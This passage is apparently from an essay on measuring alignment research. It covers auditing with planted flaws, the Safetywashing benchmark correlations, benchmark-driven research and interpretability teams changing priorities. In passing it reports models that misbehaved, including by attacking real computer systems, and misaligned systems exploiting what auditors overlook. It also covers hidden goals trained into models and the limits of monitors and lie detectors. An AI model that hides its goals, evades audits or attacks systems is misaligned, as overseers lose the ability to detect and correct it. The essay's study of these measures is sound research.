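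Marks replied that people with a real insight can often prove it by solving a problem nobody else can. In 1945, atomic physicists showed they understood something new by producing a far larger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible. Sometimes researchers can choose a suitable problem only after they have the insight. Marks also accepted that a change of concepts can make old problems irrelevant. But this applies to any problem set in advance, whether or not it has a numerical score, so a critic should explain what is wrong with auditing in particular.

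Richard answered that the greater the advance, the harder it is to predict which problems it will solve. For example, predicting which biological puzzles the theory of evolution would explain is about as hard as inventing the theory. Richard also considered the four costs healthy in a young science, where new researchers should be unsure what to work on because the subject really is confusing. Marks agreed that a bad metric is worse than none, and said the post was defending one particular metric.

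The history of protein prediction gives each of them some support. AlphaFold was a new approach, but researchers could recognise its success immediately using a score from the 1990s, because the goal of predicting a protein's shape had not changed. The score had not helped them find that approach, and for years CASP encouraged refinement methods that turned out not to matter. If alignment researchers already know roughly what they need to detect, they could use an auditing score to recognise a breakthrough. The score would be much less useful if the dangerous behaviour takes a form that nobody has thought to plant.

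Another commenter raised a related problem, known as adversarial Goodhart. Even if auditors found every planted flaw, a new model that passed the audit might still be misaligned, because a capable system working against its developers would exploit whatever they overlooked.

### Safety scores that mostly measured capability

Safety benchmarks already exist, but a model may score well on them just because it is more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They converted the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including GSM8K, to a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that best separates the models. This combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.

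Next, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to be less safe. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
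|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long passages, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, as rated by AI judges | 78.7% |
| BBQ, with enough information to answer | Social bias | 76.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | Human preference | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
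| BBQ, without enough information | Social bias | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful conduct in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Resisting the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

A company could therefore train a larger model, report a better score on TruthfulQA or ETHICS, and present this as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. More capable models did better on moral knowledge but were more sycophantic, which suggests that knowing what is right differs from doing it. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this distinction without measuring each benchmark.

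The choice of formula can matter as much as the topic. A model is well calibrated if answers given with 70 percent confidence are right 70 percent of the time. A model that gets 60 percent of its answers right and always gives its confidence as 60 percent is perfectly calibrated, while one that gets 95 percent right but always gives its confidence as 85 percent is off by 10 percentage points.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. In this simple version, the first model scores 0.24 and the second 0.06. The second model scores better despite its worse calibration because it is right more often. Across real language models, Brier scores had a correlation of 95.5 percent with accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for a measure of calibration error alone. The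 Brier score can still be useful for comparing two calibration methods on the same model, where accuracy stays much the same.

A correlation across 26 models shows that more capable models tend to get higher safety scores, but it cannot show whether a particular safety method also raises the score. Researchers can test this by comparing the same model with and without the method.

The low correlations are also imprecise. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 33 percent is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about zero to 65 percent. A benchmark with random scores would have no correlation with capability, so a low correlation does not make a safety benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge.

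A benchmark's subject is also a poor guide to what it measures. Both parts of BBQ concern social bias, but the correlation between scores and capability was 76.8 percent when the questions gave enough information to answer and −37.3 percent when they did not. BBQ included the first part only for comparison, yet Ren and colleagues note that Google DeepMind had used it as a safety measure. The correlations for ethics benchmarks varied even more, from 82.2 percent for ETHICS to −49.9 percent for MACHIAVELLI and −66.8 percent for Sycophancy. Someone who knows only that a model did well on an ethics benchmark can't tell whether it behaves better or is just more capable.

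How fast the field seems to move also depends on what people count as safety. Ren and colleagues want to count only gains that researchers can separate from general capability. But a model that understands instructions better may cause fewer accidents, which benefits its users whether or not the improvement came from safety research. Someone who counts all such gains will see faster progress than someone who counts only what safety research added.

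### Ideas that no current score would reward

Better benchmarks could still harm the field if they crowded out other kinds of work. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, borrow the term exaptation from biology, where it describes a trait that evolved for one purpose and later came to serve another. Small bones in the mammalian ear, for example, were once part of the jaw. People can also find new uses for ideas, but only if someone keeps working on those ideas while they seem uncompetitive.

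The LSTM, a neural network design from 1997, attracted little attention for years while researchers favoured methods with better benchmark results, but it was later used in voice assistants. The mathematical core of backpropagation, the method used to train modern neural networks, appeared in a 1970 Finnish master's thesis about rounding errors. AI researchers could not have set a benchmark for it because they did not know they needed it.

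Lotfi and colleagues think the danger is greater for alignment than for capability. People have to work out together what counts as aligned or safe, and they disagree, whereas whether a photograph contains a bird does not depend on who is judging. Decades of use have also shown that higher capability scores usually mean better systems. Alignment benchmarks have no such record, so researchers may make rapid progress towards whichever definition became popular first.

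This argument is strongest for questions about values, such as how a model should treat a contested political topic. It is weaker against Marks's proposal, because researchers who plant a flaw know what the auditor should find. They still have to decide which flaws to plant, and a popular set of test models could narrow the field's idea of what misalignment looks like.

One objection is that nobody can observe the ideas that researchers abandoned because of benchmarks, and every idea the paper uses as an example eventually succeeded. Lotfi and colleagues accept that they cannot identify the lost ideas. They compare the problem to conservation, where people protect many species without knowing which will prove essential. They also cite evidence that AI research has become less varied, though they name other possible causes, including the cost of computing power.

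They would keep benchmarks, but suggest that conferences rank papers separately by criteria such as novelty and performance and accept the best from each list, and that funders support exploratory work for a limited time. They say that if they are wrong, the only harm is some inefficiency. That inefficiency is harder to accept in alignment research, because if dangerous systems could arrive within a few years, money spent on ideas that take decades to produce results could have gone to methods that would be ready in time.

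### Two interpretability teams change course

One team of interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside AI models, has described how a poor measure slowed its work. In 2024, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind spent much of their time on sparse autoencoders, which express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long learned list, in the hope that each feature has a recognisable meaning. The team judged its designs by how accurately a small number of features could reproduce the original activity.

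The designs improved on this measure, but the team did not know what the improvement meant or how small the error had to be. The team learned more from practical tests. For example, it had expected classifiers built from these features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The features were useful for discovering unexpected things inside a model, but not enough to justify so much effort, so the team made this work a lower priority. It now believes its progress was "much slower than it could have been" if it had used practical tasks as the measure.

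This is unusually direct evidence that poor measurement can slow research, although the team is judging its own past after adopting a different approach. Both sides of the argument over Marks's post could cite it. The team was misled by a number that kept improving, as Richard would expect. But it discovered this by using better measures, and it doubts that it could have done so without them.

Nanda and colleagues now recommend that researchers explore freely for a limited time (about two weeks for them), then find a practical task to check what they have learned. They warn that these tasks are also proxies. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark but miss every lie the model tells without writing that.

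Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change, which Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team used to aim for a full account of the mechanisms inside a model, but now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

The team's reasons are mostly practical. A complete account has been difficult to produce, and newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so developers learn less from reading their output. Anthropic also needs to explain why its models have sometimes misbehaved, including by attacking real computer systems. Tools that translate internal activity into text have been more successful, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

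Work like this gets feedback sooner, because later incidents can show what a monitor missed. But it could leave the field with good tools for present models and little understanding of future ones. The team has kept some basic research, which reduces that risk. Two leading teams moved in the same direction within about a year, which suggests that pursuing the older goal was not proving useful, but both companies also need quick results for the models they are releasing.

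### Whether alignment research is slow

The account from Google DeepMind shows that at least one part of the field moved more slowly than it could have. But the field also shows signs of progress that a verdict of "solved" or "unsolved" would hide, as happened with other work that is hard to judge. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* argued that the systems of its day were too limited to show the deception researchers wanted to study. Researchers can now train a hidden goal into a model, and AI agents can sometimes find it.

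In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), originally written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub judges most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about later systems. These views are compatible because good behaviour by today's models is only a proxy for good behaviour by more capable ones. The proxy may be weak, since Lindsey reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" to new situations.

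HIV researchers could trust viral load because they could check it against deaths recorded in earlier trials. Alignment researchers have no comparable record of catastrophes. They could still test their measures on smaller failures, for instance by checking whether models that do better in audits before release cause fewer incidents afterwards. Companies now release models often enough to make this practical. If audit scores predicted incidents well, researchers could say how quickly they were reducing ordinary misbehaviour. They would still not know whether the same scores predict what a model would do with an opportunity no earlier model has had, and researchers cannot yet tell whether progress on that question is fast or slow.
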